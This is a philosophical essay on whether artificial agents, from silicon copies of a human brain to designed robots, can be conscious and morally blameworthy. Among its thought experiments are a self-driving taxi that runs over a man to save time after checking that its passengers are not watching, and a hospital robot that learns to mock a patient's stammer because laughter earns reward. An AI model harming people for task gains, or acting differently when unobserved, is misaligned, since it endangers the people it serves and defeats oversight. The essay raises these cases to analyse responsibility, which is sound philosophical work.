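Now suppose that surgeons replace Babila's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip receives and sends the signals its neuron would have. In the end she has no neurons left.

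Babila's functional organisation stays the same throughout. Chalmers defines this as a set of components, the states each can be in, and the ways those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. She would therefore still do whatever she would have done before, in any circumstances. If control consists in facts about what she would do in different circumstances, the chips preserve it by definition. They do not preserve her experiences by definition, but Chalmers argues that she would keep them.

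1. Assume, for the sake of argument, that the neural version is conscious and the silicon version is not.
2. A series of cases connects them, each differing from the last by one neuron, and all with the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either stops abruptly or fades away.
4. If it stops abruptly, swapping a single neuron for its chip and back again would switch a whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers thinks no known law of nature has a jump like that.
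5. If it fades, someone halfway along sees pale pink where she used to see bright red, yet sincerely says that she sees bright red. She is rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything she experiences.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon version is probably conscious.

Chalmers also asks whether the silicon version might be conscious but see blue where the neural version sees red. If so, the series must include two cases in which experience differs noticeably although at most a tenth of the brain differs. Suppose surgeons give the first person a spare silicon circuit for that tenth and a switch that changes which circuit is in use. Each flip would make the apple in front of her look blue instead of red, or red again, yet she would notice nothing, because her functional organisation never changes. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He concludes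 that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences, though he says his arguments show only that this is plausible and do not prove it.

Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as his neurons are replaced and hears his own voice say, against his will, that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to correspond to something in his head, and that the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before. This seems right. Ned Block's objection is harder to answer. Chalmers says that a person halfway through the replacement is rational and that nothing in her is malfunctioning, but he judges this by her functional organisation. If experience depends on neurons, her ability to observe her own experiences has broken down, so Chalmers begs the question by saying that it works normally.

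Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers another reply for someone who thinks only brains are conscious. He suggests that an experience might be a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it is vague what counts as a brain, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap. After enough replacements, there is no fact about whether the thing in Babila's skull is still a brain, and so no fact about whether she still has her experience of bright red. But she definitely doesn't have a different one, such as pale pink. So nobody in the series is plainly wrong about a faded experience, and no single chip ends her experience. The reply assumes, controversially, that it can be indeterminate whether someone is conscious and that experiences are patterns of this kind. But a biological theorist can consistently accept both assumptions, which weakens Chalmers's argument.

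Performing the operation would not settle whether the silicon Babila was conscious, because she would say she felt fine either way. According to Downes, Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the "audience problem" because the people who most need convincing have no reason to trust her report.

It may also be impossible to make the chips. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports difficulties that the philosopher Rosa Cao and others have raised. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so their signalling is hard to separate from the processes that keep them alive.

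Chalmers can reply that if no chip can do a neuron's job, there is no silicon copy to serve as a counterexample to his principle. But then the principle doesn't support premise 6, because, as Mogensen notes, it only implies what such a copy would experience if the laws of nature allowed one.

Blameworthiness does not require an exact match with a human brain. Coffee changes the activity of Babila's neurons but does not make her any less cruel. A machine that worked differently in detail might still recognise reasons and act on them, although Chalmers's argument would then not tell us whether it was conscious. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026) avoids this problem by arguing that some species elsewhere in the universe are made of substantially different materials from us, and that some of those species are conscious. This supports the view that other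 materials could support consciousness, but those materials might all be living ones.

### Running Babila as a program

The last copy uses a computer instead of a separate chip for each neuron. The computer stores numbers that describe the state of every neuron in Babila's brain, updates them according to rules, and uses the results to move a robot body. Chalmers thinks his reasoning extends to cases like this. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, then combining their jobs until one person does them all and keeps written records of each component's state. He says the system will have the experiences as long as the causal organisation survives, even among marks on paper.

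Searle disagreed. In a dialogue from 1980 that Gudmunsen quotes, he said that a man-made machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, because "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He allowed that a different chemistry might work too, but denied that anything could understand solely because it was running the right program. A program manipulates symbols without regard to their meaning, and he thought the symbols had meaning only for the people who write and use the program. He gave the same answer about simulated neurons, saying in a passage quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses* that simulating the formal structure of neuron firings leaves out the brain's causal properties.

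On Searle's view, the simulated Babila lacks understanding. The program doesn't know that your foot is a foot or that stamping on it hurts, so it fails the epistemic condition. It doesn't recognise reasons either, even if its behaviour changes with them exactly as Babila's would.

However, a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. The charge in one part of the memory changes the charge in another, and the robot can step on your foot. Searle would say that these are the wrong causes, and that attaching a camera only gives the program more symbols. But the optic nerve delivers only electrical pulses to the brain, and people come to understand what they see. Searle thought it was an empirical question which causes produce understanding, and until somebody answers it, there is little reason to be sure that a computer lacks the right ones.

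Seth draws a related distinction between simulating something and realising it. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm, but a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. Control seems more like chess than rain, because if the simulation responds to reasons as Babila does, it is hard to see what real control would add. Seth allows that an accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is mostly about what a system does. Simulating experience, however, may not produce experience, just as simulating rain does not produce water.

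### What biology might add

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting the guess when the signals don't fit. Some of these guesses concern the body's own condition, such as its blood pressure, and help keep it within the limits of survival. Seth thinks emotions depend on these bodily guesses, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad. Even single cells work to stay alive, constantly rebuilding themselves in a way that computers don't.

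Seth also makes an argument about energy. Ordinary software can move from one machine to another because the hardware keeps correcting errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. This correction takes a lot of energy, and brains are very energy-efficient. He therefore suggests that if brains compute at all, their computations probably can't be separated from the tissue that performs them.

This might explain why our experiences are as they are, but it doesn't by itself show that nothing could have experiences without a body to keep alive. Aircraft wings, for comparison, produce lift without being alive. Seth thinks that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. He also accepts that life need not be based on carbon.

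If Seth is right, the simulated Babila feels nothing, including any satisfaction when you wince. She might still have control and understanding, unless these depend on experience. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. On the first, computers can't match the broad abilities of conscious animals, perhaps because of something special about metabolism. That would threaten control as well as experience, but this version becomes harder to believe with every new ability that computers acquire. On the second, a computer could have all those abilities and still not be conscious, because consciousness requires fine-grained processes that computers lack. This version doesn't threaten control, and new abilities can't refute it.

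Someone who denies on biological grounds that computers can be conscious must say how consciousness is linked to biology. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, looks for the link that would be decisive. Conscious machines would be impossible if every experience were identical with a biological state, or if biological states merely produced experiences by a law of nature, as a dualist might hold. Identity is therefore not the decisive issue. The biological state also needn't be sufficient for the experience. Seeing red might also require a red thing in front of you, or experience might depend on a functional state that only living tissue can produce.

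All of these views imply that, given the laws of nature, anything that has an experience must have a biological state. Saad calls this the biological requirement. He argues that evidence about biology should be judged mainly by how it bears on this requirement, but he does not argue that the requirement is true. For example, finding a neural state that was present in humans exactly when they were conscious would not establish the requirement, because a functional state that computers could share might always accompany the neural one.

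The biological requirement would rule out a conscious computer, but not the laboratory copy, which is as biological as Babila. It would rule out a blameworthy computer only if blameworthiness requires experience, which philosophers dispute. The strong conclusion, that a digital computer could be blameworthy, is therefore less secure than the weak one, but how much less depends on what "blameworthy" means. A program with no experiences might still show ruthlessness, which would be enough for attributability if the program understood what it was doing. It is harder to see how the program could deserve to suffer if it could not suffer.

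### How far brain simulation has come

Nobody is close to simulating Babila. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images of thousands of thin slices of a single brain, and people corrected its mistakes.

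Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a working model, also published in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. A connection's strength depends on its number of synapses, and the chemical that the neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the next one. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its proboscis to feed. The model also identified a circuit for cleaning the antennae. More than 90% of the predictions they checked against experiments were correct.

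The model did this even though it gave all its neurons the same electrical properties and ignored hormones and learning. At least for these simple behaviours, much of the biological detail that Seth and Cao emphasise made little difference. This supports premise 6 only modestly, because extending a proboscis towards sugar is much simpler than recognising a reason. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated fly body, but its engineers supplied the controllers that turned the activity of a few neurons into movements.

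Larger simulations exist, but they are not copies of individual brains. In late 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The team generated the wiring from data about mouse brains in general, since nobody had mapped every connection in a single mouse's cortex.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and perhaps 100 trillion synapses, two million times as many. In 2024, researchers published a detailed map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample.

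Even a complete map of Babila's brain might not be enough, because images of dead tissue show where the synapses are but only roughly how strong each one is. Rough estimates were enough to predict how a fly feeds. Copying Babila's wish to hurt you could require much more accurate ones, and slight errors might produce someone who had never wanted to hurt anybody.

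## Ernie and Plum, agents designed to do what their makers want

The engineers who copied Babila did not choose her character. They copied her as she was, including her wish to hurt you. People who design an agent usually begin with a purpose and give the agent a character that serves it. This difference may be a problem for premise 5, which is that being made does not take away an agent's capacities or blameworthiness. An artificial agent with all of Babila's capacities might still be blameless because somebody else decided what it would want.

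### Ernie, Plum and Beth

Philosophers usually discuss this possibility through stories about manipulated people. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys the main ones. In a story by Alfred Mele, a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact present state. She works out that a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms will grow into a man who brings the event about if she places it in a woman named Mary. She assembles that zygote in Mary and never interferes again.

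Suppose the event is that you get hurt. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, considers whether to step on your foot, judges that it would be best, and does it. He is rational and self-controlled, and he would have held back if a police officer had been watching. Many people still feel he is not responsible. Diana's plan covers only one act, whereas the makers of a machine care about most of what it does. Gudmunsen therefore prefers a version that Mele also suggested, in which Diana wants Ernie to perform every act of his life.

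Derk Pereboom tells four stories about Professor Plum, who kills someone called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists can stimulate Plum's brain by remote control. They press a button just before he starts to think about White, which makes his reasoning selfish enough for him to decide to kill. He would not have done it otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day decide to kill White.
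3. Plum grew up in a selfish society, which taught him to reason in the same way.
4. Plum came to reason this way in an ordinary deterministic world, where nobody manipulated him.

In all four cases Plum responds to reasons and approves of his own motives, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. If determinism is true, everyone is in Plum's position in the fourth case.

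Michael McKenna reverses the argument, starting with the fourth Plum. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should suspend judgement about him. If neighbouring cases do not differ in any relevant way, she should also suspend judgement about the first Plum, who is manipulated at the press of a button. Most people probably feel surer of their judgement about the first Plum than about the fourth, which favours Pereboom. But McKenna doubts that our intuitions about blame, which developed in ordinary life, are reliable in cases so unlike it.

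Mele's other well-known story is about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth enjoys many other things, and the dean cannot persuade her to work harder, so he hires scientists to replace her values with copies of Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new love of work but endorses it completely. She and Ann are now psychological twins, yet Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, so he concludes that the difference must lie in their histories.

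### From manipulation to design

Pereboom's argument threatens human responsibility in general. Someone who wants to exempt machines but not people needs a different one:

1. Ernie has every capacity that blameworthiness requires, but he is not blameworthy for what Diana designed him to do.
2. He is excused because another agent shaped his character for a purpose.
3. The makers of an artificial agent also shape its character for a purpose.

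Therefore an artificial agent is not blameworthy for what its makers designed it to do, even if it has every capacity.

Step 2 is needed to distinguish this argument from Pereboom's. If Ernie's excuse were that earlier causes determined what he did, Babila would have the same excuse in a deterministic world. Anyone who exempts Ernie but blames Babila has to find a difference between them.

Step 1 is doubtful if "blameworthy" is meant in the attributability sense. Ernie stepped on your foot because he wanted to hurt you, which shows that he is cruel. Diana's plan explains how he became cruel but does not make him less cruel. The argument is more plausible if "blameworthy" means that you may fittingly resent Ernie or demand an apology, or that he deserves to suffer.

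Even in those senses, step 1 rests on an intuition, and Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support Mele's argument. Some philosophers suspect that people blame Diana and mistakenly infer that Ernie must be innocent. Two people can be fully to blame for the same killing, as when one hires the other to do it. Mele suggested testing the suspicion by imagining that Diana is "stark raving mad" and therefore not responsible. Anyone who still wants to excuse Ernie in that case is not doing so just because they blame Diana.

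### Whether history matters

Philosophers who take a soft line on a manipulation case accept that the manipulated agent is not responsible and explain what sets him apart from ordinary people, usually something in his history. Those who take a hard line maintain that he is responsible. A philosopher can take the soft line on some cases and the hard line on others.

Harry Frankfurt took the hard line on nearly all of them. He held that people are responsible for what they do if they identify with the motives they act on, wherever those motives came from. Beth identifies with her love of work as fully as Ann does. Gary Watson agreed that history is irrelevant, and argued that if another agent's purposeful influence could take away freedom, so could the influence of nature.

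Another of Mele's stories makes this hard to believe. Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and give her those of Chuck, a killer who had deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty. She kills a neighbour the next afternoon. Frankfurt's view implies that Sally is as responsible for this killing as Chuck is for his.

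Some hard-liners try to make this easier to accept. McKenna once suggested that agents like Sally are just as responsible as people like Chuck for what they do after the manipulation, but that people like Chuck can also be responsible for their characters. Taylor Cyr thinks compatibilists should hold some manipulated agents responsible to a lesser degree. Both compromises are sensible, and neither exempts Sally. On these views, if Sally resembles a designed machine, design might reduce blame without removing it.

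Fischer and Ravizza take the soft line on Sally. They think an agent is responsible only if his way of making decisions responds to reasons and is his own. He makes it his own by taking responsibility for it, which involves coming to see himself, on good evidence, as the source of what he does and as a fair target of attitudes like resentment. This historical condition is positive because it requires a certain kind of past, whereas Mele's negative condition rules out certain pasts, such as one in which other people implanted values by bypassing the agent's ability to assess and change them. Fischer defends the positive kind of condition against Mele in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).

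Both conditions can excuse Sally and Beth, but neither excuses Ernie. Diana finished her work before Ernie had any values to erase or judgement to bypass, and he then grew up as other people do. Fischer accepts this result. He excuses the first Plum but not the second, because the neuroscientists who programmed the second Plum gave him ways of reasoning that became his own. Mele likewise thinks that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible. So the theories that best explain why Beth's history matters do not support step 1.

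Fischer also offers a direct reason to doubt that Diana's purpose matters. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way and intend him to perform that same act thirty years later. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. Unlike them, Diana can make sure that she gets what she wants. But if John and Mary happened to produce the same zygote, their son would have the same character as Diana's Ernie and the same control over his actions.

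### An adult who is one minute old

To tell these theories apart, we need an agent who comes into being fully formed, such as the copy of Babila from the laboratory. Suppose she stamps on your foot a minute after leaving the tank. We can set aside the worry that a creature without a past, like Swampman, has no thoughts.

On Frankfurt's view she is to blame, because she wants to hurt you and approves of wanting it. She also meets Mele's negative condition, since she did not exist until the copying was complete and so nobody could have bypassed her judgement. But she fails Fischer and Ravizza's positive condition, because she has not yet taken responsibility for anything. She seems to remember years of answering for what she did, but somebody else lived those years.

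Suppose that you cry out, and she understands that she has hurt you, sees that she could stop, and stamps again. It is hard to see what another month of life would add to her control or understanding. A defender of the positive condition can object that she has had no chance to test her picture of herself against evidence, but your cry is evidence, and your complaint will be more. If a past is necessary at all, a short one seems enough, and a robot could acquire it within a few days of meeting people. In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012), Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby set conditions on moral agency strict enough that an agent must in some sense be alive, but even they allow that it need not have evolved and could in principle have a history like Swampman's.

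The negative condition seems to draw an arbitrary line. Imagine that the engineers start with a copy of someone kind and want her to be cruel. She meets the condition if they change the pattern before she wakes, but fails it if they wake her, wait a minute and then make the same change. The same people install the same values for the same purpose, yet she is excused only in the second case. Mele could reply that in the second case the engineers destroyed the values of someone who already existed. That is a serious wrong to her, but it is not obvious that it excuses what she then does to you.

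Being made fully formed therefore does not seem to remove an agent's responsibility. If having a maker can remove it, the reason is more likely to be the maker's purpose than the agent's lack of a past.

### Robots with engineered histories

People who deny that robots could be responsible often name some capacity that robots lack, and roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2016) avoids this exchange by granting robots every capacity for the sake of argument, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. It uses Mele's account to argue that such robots might still not be responsible because of how they got these capacities. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019), which gives a later version of the argument, concludes that products of engineering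 cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires. It also denies that robots could bear even part of the responsibility for what people and machines do together.

Hakli and Mäkelä think an agent can be autonomous in a deterministic world as long as its choices come from its own authentic goals and values, so their argument does not rely on determinism. But a robot switched on for the first time is more like Ernie than Beth. It had no earlier values for its engineers to override, and Mele's account gives no reason to call its values inauthentic.

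The 2016 paper contains a story that also counts against its conclusion. A soldier's son adopts his tyrannical father's values and kills for a living. After some years he grows uneasy, reflects on what he has done, and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone could imagine the same of a robot, such as one that tires of its factory job and takes up mathematics. However, they later accept that robots could examine their values and keep those that reasons best support, which is the same ability the son used to escape his father's influence.

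Courtenage (2023) replies in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that when a machine examines or even rewrites its own rules, it uses standards its makers gave it, so every revision carries the original manipulation forward. But the soldier's son also used a mind that his genes and his father had given him. Nobody can examine all their values at once from a standpoint that nobody else helped shape, so if responsibility required this, no human would be responsible.

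Courtenage's own objection is that design resembles covert manipulation. He distinguishes between limiting what someone can do and shaping what they want. If a hidden controller would block you from doing anything except harming a man, you may still be to blame for the particular harm you freely choose. You are not to blame if the controller has altered your mind so that you cannot conceive of sparing him. Courtenage thinks machines are always in the second position, because makers have to design a machine so that they can be sure it will pursue their goal.

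He thinks adding chance to the machine would not help, because the makers would have decided where to put it. De Marco and Cyr describe a parallel human case, in which scientists change a kind woman called Paru much as they changed Sally, but in a world without determinism. When Paru decides to kill one of her neighbours, she could kill the other instead, and she might also pass out. Many people who excuse Sally will excuse Paru too, so manipulation can be a problem for libertarians as well as compatibilists.

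Courtenage exempts companies from his argument, even though people design them too. A company's directors have wills of their own that its founding documents do not control, and they can change its goals. He adds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that groups depend too much on their members to be responsible in their own right. Courtenage's exemption may also support the case for responsible machines more than he intends, because a system that learns from the world picks up some of its dispositions from people and events that its designers never chose, so their influence on it is not total either.

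Courtenage comes close to admitting this when he discusses weak design. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which must learn how from happy people. Such a loose design might leave the robot free enough to be responsible, though he does not say how loose it would have to be. But responsibility then depends on how much the makers determined, so being designed is not by itself an excuse.

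Elena Popa makes a related objection in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but argues that they cannot be responsible because they rely on human goals and values that their makers built in. Children also get their first values from other people. Depending on others for one's first values is different from depending on them for every later change, and only some machines depend on others that much.

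### Gudmunsen's missing condition

To exempt Ernie while blaming ordinary people, Gudmunsen adapts a proposal by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the causal source of an act as whatever has the strongest and most reliable causal connection to it. If you travel home, the source is normally your decision, because you would have gone home in many different circumstances if you had decided to, and would not have gone if you had decided not to. In a manipulation case, the source is the manipulator's intention. Diana would have assembled a different zygote if Ernie's would not have produced the act she wanted.

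Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a driver who hit a pothole because he was culpably distracted would still be responsible for the crash, even if the pothole was its causal source. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that only other agents can take away autonomy. He holds that a person is not responsible for an act if its causal source is something another agent did. The other agent need not have intended the act. If Diana foresees that implanting the zygote will also change what Mary values, Gudmunsen thinks Diana manipulates Mary too, even if Diana does not care about the change.

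Gudmunsen thinks most human acts pass this test because they come from the agent's own reasoning or from evolved needs, such as the desire for salt. He holds that existing machines fail it because their makers would have built them differently if the same result had required it. A designed agent could pass if its acts had a source in chance or natural forces such as evolution. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory, though they are harder to design on some theories than on others.

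A simpler reply to the design objection is that learned flexibility is enough, but this holds only for a machine whose history is more like Ernie's than Beth's. A machine that learns makes many decisions that its makers neither control nor foresee, and human beings are not the ultimate source of their decisions either. This is a good answer to the complaint that a machine only carries out instructions. But Beth is as flexible as Ann, and the dean could not have foreseen everything she would do. If Beth's history excuses her, it does so despite her flexibility.

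### Parents, gene editors and trainers

Parents often succeed in shaping their children's characters. If purposeful shaping were always an excuse, a person whose parents had carefully taught her to be honest would deserve no credit for honesty. Parents usually teach a child to ask questions and to notice when somebody is hurt, which later helps her to reject some of what they taught her. Gudmunsen is more willing to excuse a person whom a cult has indoctrinated from birth. This is plausible if the cult prevented her from recognising certain reasons, but then she lacks a capacity, and premise 5 concerns only agents who lack no such capacity.

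Like Diana's work, gene editing begins earlier in life than teaching. Jürgen Habermas worried that people could no longer see their lives as their own if somebody else had chosen their genes. Suppose one couple edits an embryo to make their child bolder, and another couple's child gets the same version of the gene by chance. Both children grow up bold and later step on your foot to impress their friends. They understand equally well that it hurts, and are equally able to stop. It would be odd to resent only the child who got the gene by chance. Gudmunsen reaches a similar verdict about someone whose designer changed a single gene to protect her from cancer, because the change explains so little of what she does.

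Engineers who use rewards to train a machine have much more control over it than parents have over a child, but they rarely choose its dispositions one at a time. They write a rule that scores what the machine does, and after each attempt a procedure adjusts the machine's internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After many rounds the machine behaves in ways that earn high scores, though several quite different characters might have scored equally well.

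Suppose engineers reward a hospital robot whenever patients laugh, and it learns that mocking one man's stammer makes the others laugh. The robot has every capacity Babila has, so it knows how much this hurts the man and could tell a joke instead. The engineers would have been happy with jokes, and if the robot had never started mocking him, they would not have retrained it to do so. On Deery and Nahmias's test, the source of the mockery therefore seems to be the robot's own character more than anything the engineers did.

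Gudmunsen would disagree, because he thinks every detail of a designed agent's conduct traces back to its design. But he does not treat parents as the source of everything their child does, even though it all traces back to their decision to conceive. His condition requires a stronger connection, and engineers who set only a target may not have that connection to what the robot does. If they had rewarded the robot for humiliating people, the connection would be much closer. The engineers would then be to blame as well, but the robot would know just as much about what it was doing.

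Training differs from upbringing in other ways. Engineers can run the training a thousand times and keep only the machine they like best, and they can start again with a different kind of brain. This gives them more power over the outcome, but it does not mean that the machine they keep has less control over what it does. They can also retrain a finished machine that already has values and can assess them, which is much closer to what the dean did to Beth. On Mele's account, the hospital robot might be responsible for its cruelty if that cruelty came from its first training, but not if it came from an update that erased its kindness overnight. If the engineers had changed the robot's mind by arguing with it, that would undermine its responsibility no more than being persuaded by an argument undermines a person's.

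### Purposeful causes and blind ones

Evolution shaped Babila's mind, and evolution has no purposes. This makes her a better candidate for moral responsibility than Ernie only if purposeful causes undermine responsibility in a way that purposeless ones do not. We can test this by taking the purpose out of a story and leaving the rest unchanged. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who starts out as kind as Sally once was. One night a strange electromagnetic storm passes over Natalie's house, and she wakes with values much like those the psychologists gave Sally. She decides to kill her neighbour.

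If Natalie has an excuse, it cannot be that another agent shaped her for a purpose. Her excuse is more likely that something suddenly replaced her values, bypassing her own judgement, and that did not happen to Ernie. If she has no excuse, it is hard to see why Sally should have one, since they woke up in the same condition. Either way, the purpose makes no difference to whether an agent is responsible.

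Gudmunsen thinks the two women differ. He discusses a version of Beth who gets Ann's values by passing through an electrical field, and says she is autonomous unless somebody arranged the field. He compares her to people whose characters depend on luck, such as those born in Nazi Germany, whom we still hold responsible. But people born there grew up with their values and had years to question them, while this version of Beth had one night. She also cannot tell whether anybody arranged the field, and her reasoning and values are the same either way.

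Diana's determination to have you hurt does not show that Ernie, once he existed, had any less control over his foot than Babila had over hers. A defender of the design objection might say that an outcome is harder to avoid when someone intends it. A storm might easily have missed Natalie's house, whereas Diana would have kept trying until she had a zygote that would do what she wanted. But if she had rejected this zygote and assembled another, somebody other than Ernie would have grown up to step on your foot.

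## A self-driving taxi that runs a man over to save time

Ernie, Plum and the copies of Babila are imagined to have all the capacities of an adult human. Real machines have far fewer, but Altehenger and colleagues use an example of two taxis to argue that some machines that exist now, or soon will, can be blameworthy in the attributability sense.

Travis is a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. His passengers are deep in conversation. He can't drive round the man, and stopping or turning back would take time, so he drives over him. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same things about traffic rules. It monitors its passengers and surroundings, and detects a man lying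 in a similar lane. It infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, so it runs him over.

Most people would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think anyone who excuses Tesber has to find a relevant difference between the two. The obvious candidate is that Travis really does not care about the man, whereas a car can "not care" only figuratively. They reply with a theory of caring that covers both Travis and Tesber.

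### Desire as reward learning

The theory comes from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that caring about something means desiring it intrinsically, not just as a means to something else. Good will is an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, or for some part of it, such as relieving suffering or not killing people. Ill will is an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad. An agent is blameworthy for an act if ill will or a lack of good will explains why the act made sense given what the agent wanted. Neither Travis nor Tesber wants anyone to die, so neither shows ill will, and at most they both lack good will.

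Arpaly and Schroeder identify an intrinsic desire with a state of a system that learns from rewards. On their theory, an agent intrinsically desires that p if representing that p makes a positive learning signal more likely. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If the smile is at least partly unexpected, seeing it makes Louis's brain more likely to release a learning signal. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and responding as he did, so he is more likely to respond that way again. According to the theory, Louis's desire for people to smile at him is this effect of smiles on his learning.

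Engineers already build systems like this using reinforcement learning, which trains machines with rewards. If representing a profit triggers Tesber's learning signal but representing that it has spared someone's life does not, then Tesber intrinsically desires profit and has no intrinsic desire to spare people.

Engineers often switch off a system's learning before they put it into service. Taken literally, the theory then implies that Tesber stops wanting profit when its learning is switched off, even though it drives exactly as before. Altehenger and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a taxi that uses reinforcement learning to become more efficient. Someone who wants to attribute desires to a taxi that no longer learns could use another theory of desire.

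On the standard functionalist theory, to want profit is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it. Altehenger and colleagues reject the objection that Tesber has no beliefs because real beliefs must help produce speech. They answer that this requirement would also deny beliefs to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia. Other philosophers say that a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. Tesber has a stronger claim to desires than Swampman on this theory, because design and training can give its states functions. The theory least favourable to Tesber is that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. But Altehenger and colleagues say we can't rule out that a taxi could have feelings, because nobody knows which physical properties feelings depend on. Most of these theories therefore allow something without living tissue to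 have desires, which supports premise 6 for one ingredient of blameworthiness.

### When a missing desire explains an act

Tesber's lack of good will makes it blameworthy only if that lack explains what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder note that a lack of rain is a good explanation of a failed harvest, while a lack of aliens who make every living thing immortal is a bad one, even though such aliens would also have saved the crops. The rain could easily have come, but the aliens could not. Altehenger and colleagues infer that a missing desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had that desire and would then have acted differently. Tesber passes this test, they say, because its designers could have given it a desire not to kill people, or it could have learned one. Dogs and toddlers fail because their biology prevents them from easily having such a desire, so the account does not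 imply that they are blameworthy.

The test gives an awkward result for some people. Suppose Travis had been born with a brain that would have kept him from caring about others whatever his upbringing. Under the test, his indifference would no longer explain the killing, yet he would seem just as ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues themselves cite several philosophers who hold that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They could drop the test and accept that toddlers and some animals are blameworthy in this limited sense. They say this would not be a disaster, though it is harder to accept for a rattlesnake than for a spiteful five-year-old.

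Altehenger and colleagues answer other objections by stressing how little attributability implies. Many people find it absurd to blame a taxi, but the claim is only that disapproval fits what Tesber did, not that Tesber deserves punishment. They reply to Hakli and Mäkelä that Tesber's ruthlessness, like Ernie's cruelty, would be real even though somebody else produced it. They also reject Carissa Véliz's view that nothing without feelings can have a quality of will, but do not argue against it at length.

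### Not caring and not understanding

Travis knows what a person is and what it means to kill one. It is less clear what Tesber knows. One version of Tesber might sort whatever is ahead by size and estimate the damage to its bumper. It would classify the man as a low, soft obstacle. A second version might tell people from sandbags and predict that the man will die and that his family will grieve and sue, but use these predictions only to calculate whether it will lose money.

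The version of the taxi that sees only obstacles does not seem ruthless, because an agent can't disregard a man's life without some understanding that there is a life to disregard. But the test about missing desires may not excuse this taxi, since engineers could fairly easily have added a detector for people and a desire to spare them. The account therefore also needs to require that the agent represents what it fails to care about, so that ignorance is not treated as indifference.

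The version that predicts the family's grief is much more like Travis. It may still understand only that other people treat the man as if he matters, and not that he does matter. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths have the same limited understanding. If a psychopath who does is blameworthy in the attributability sense, it is hard to see why this taxi would not be. But a taxi that responds to a man's death only as a business risk is not receptive to moral reasons, so it is not accountable in the sense that would justify resentment or demands for amends.

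Altehenger and colleagues' description does not settle which version Tesber is. Tesber checks whether anybody is watching, which suggests that it expects people to object. But it may have learned only that its earnings fall after certain manoeuvres when passengers are facing the road. Engineers could test this with situations that its training never covered, such as telling it that a hidden camera is filming the lane. If it then stopped for the man but drove over a sandbag, it would at least know that people object to running over a man but not a sandbag.

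### A formula for the degree of blame

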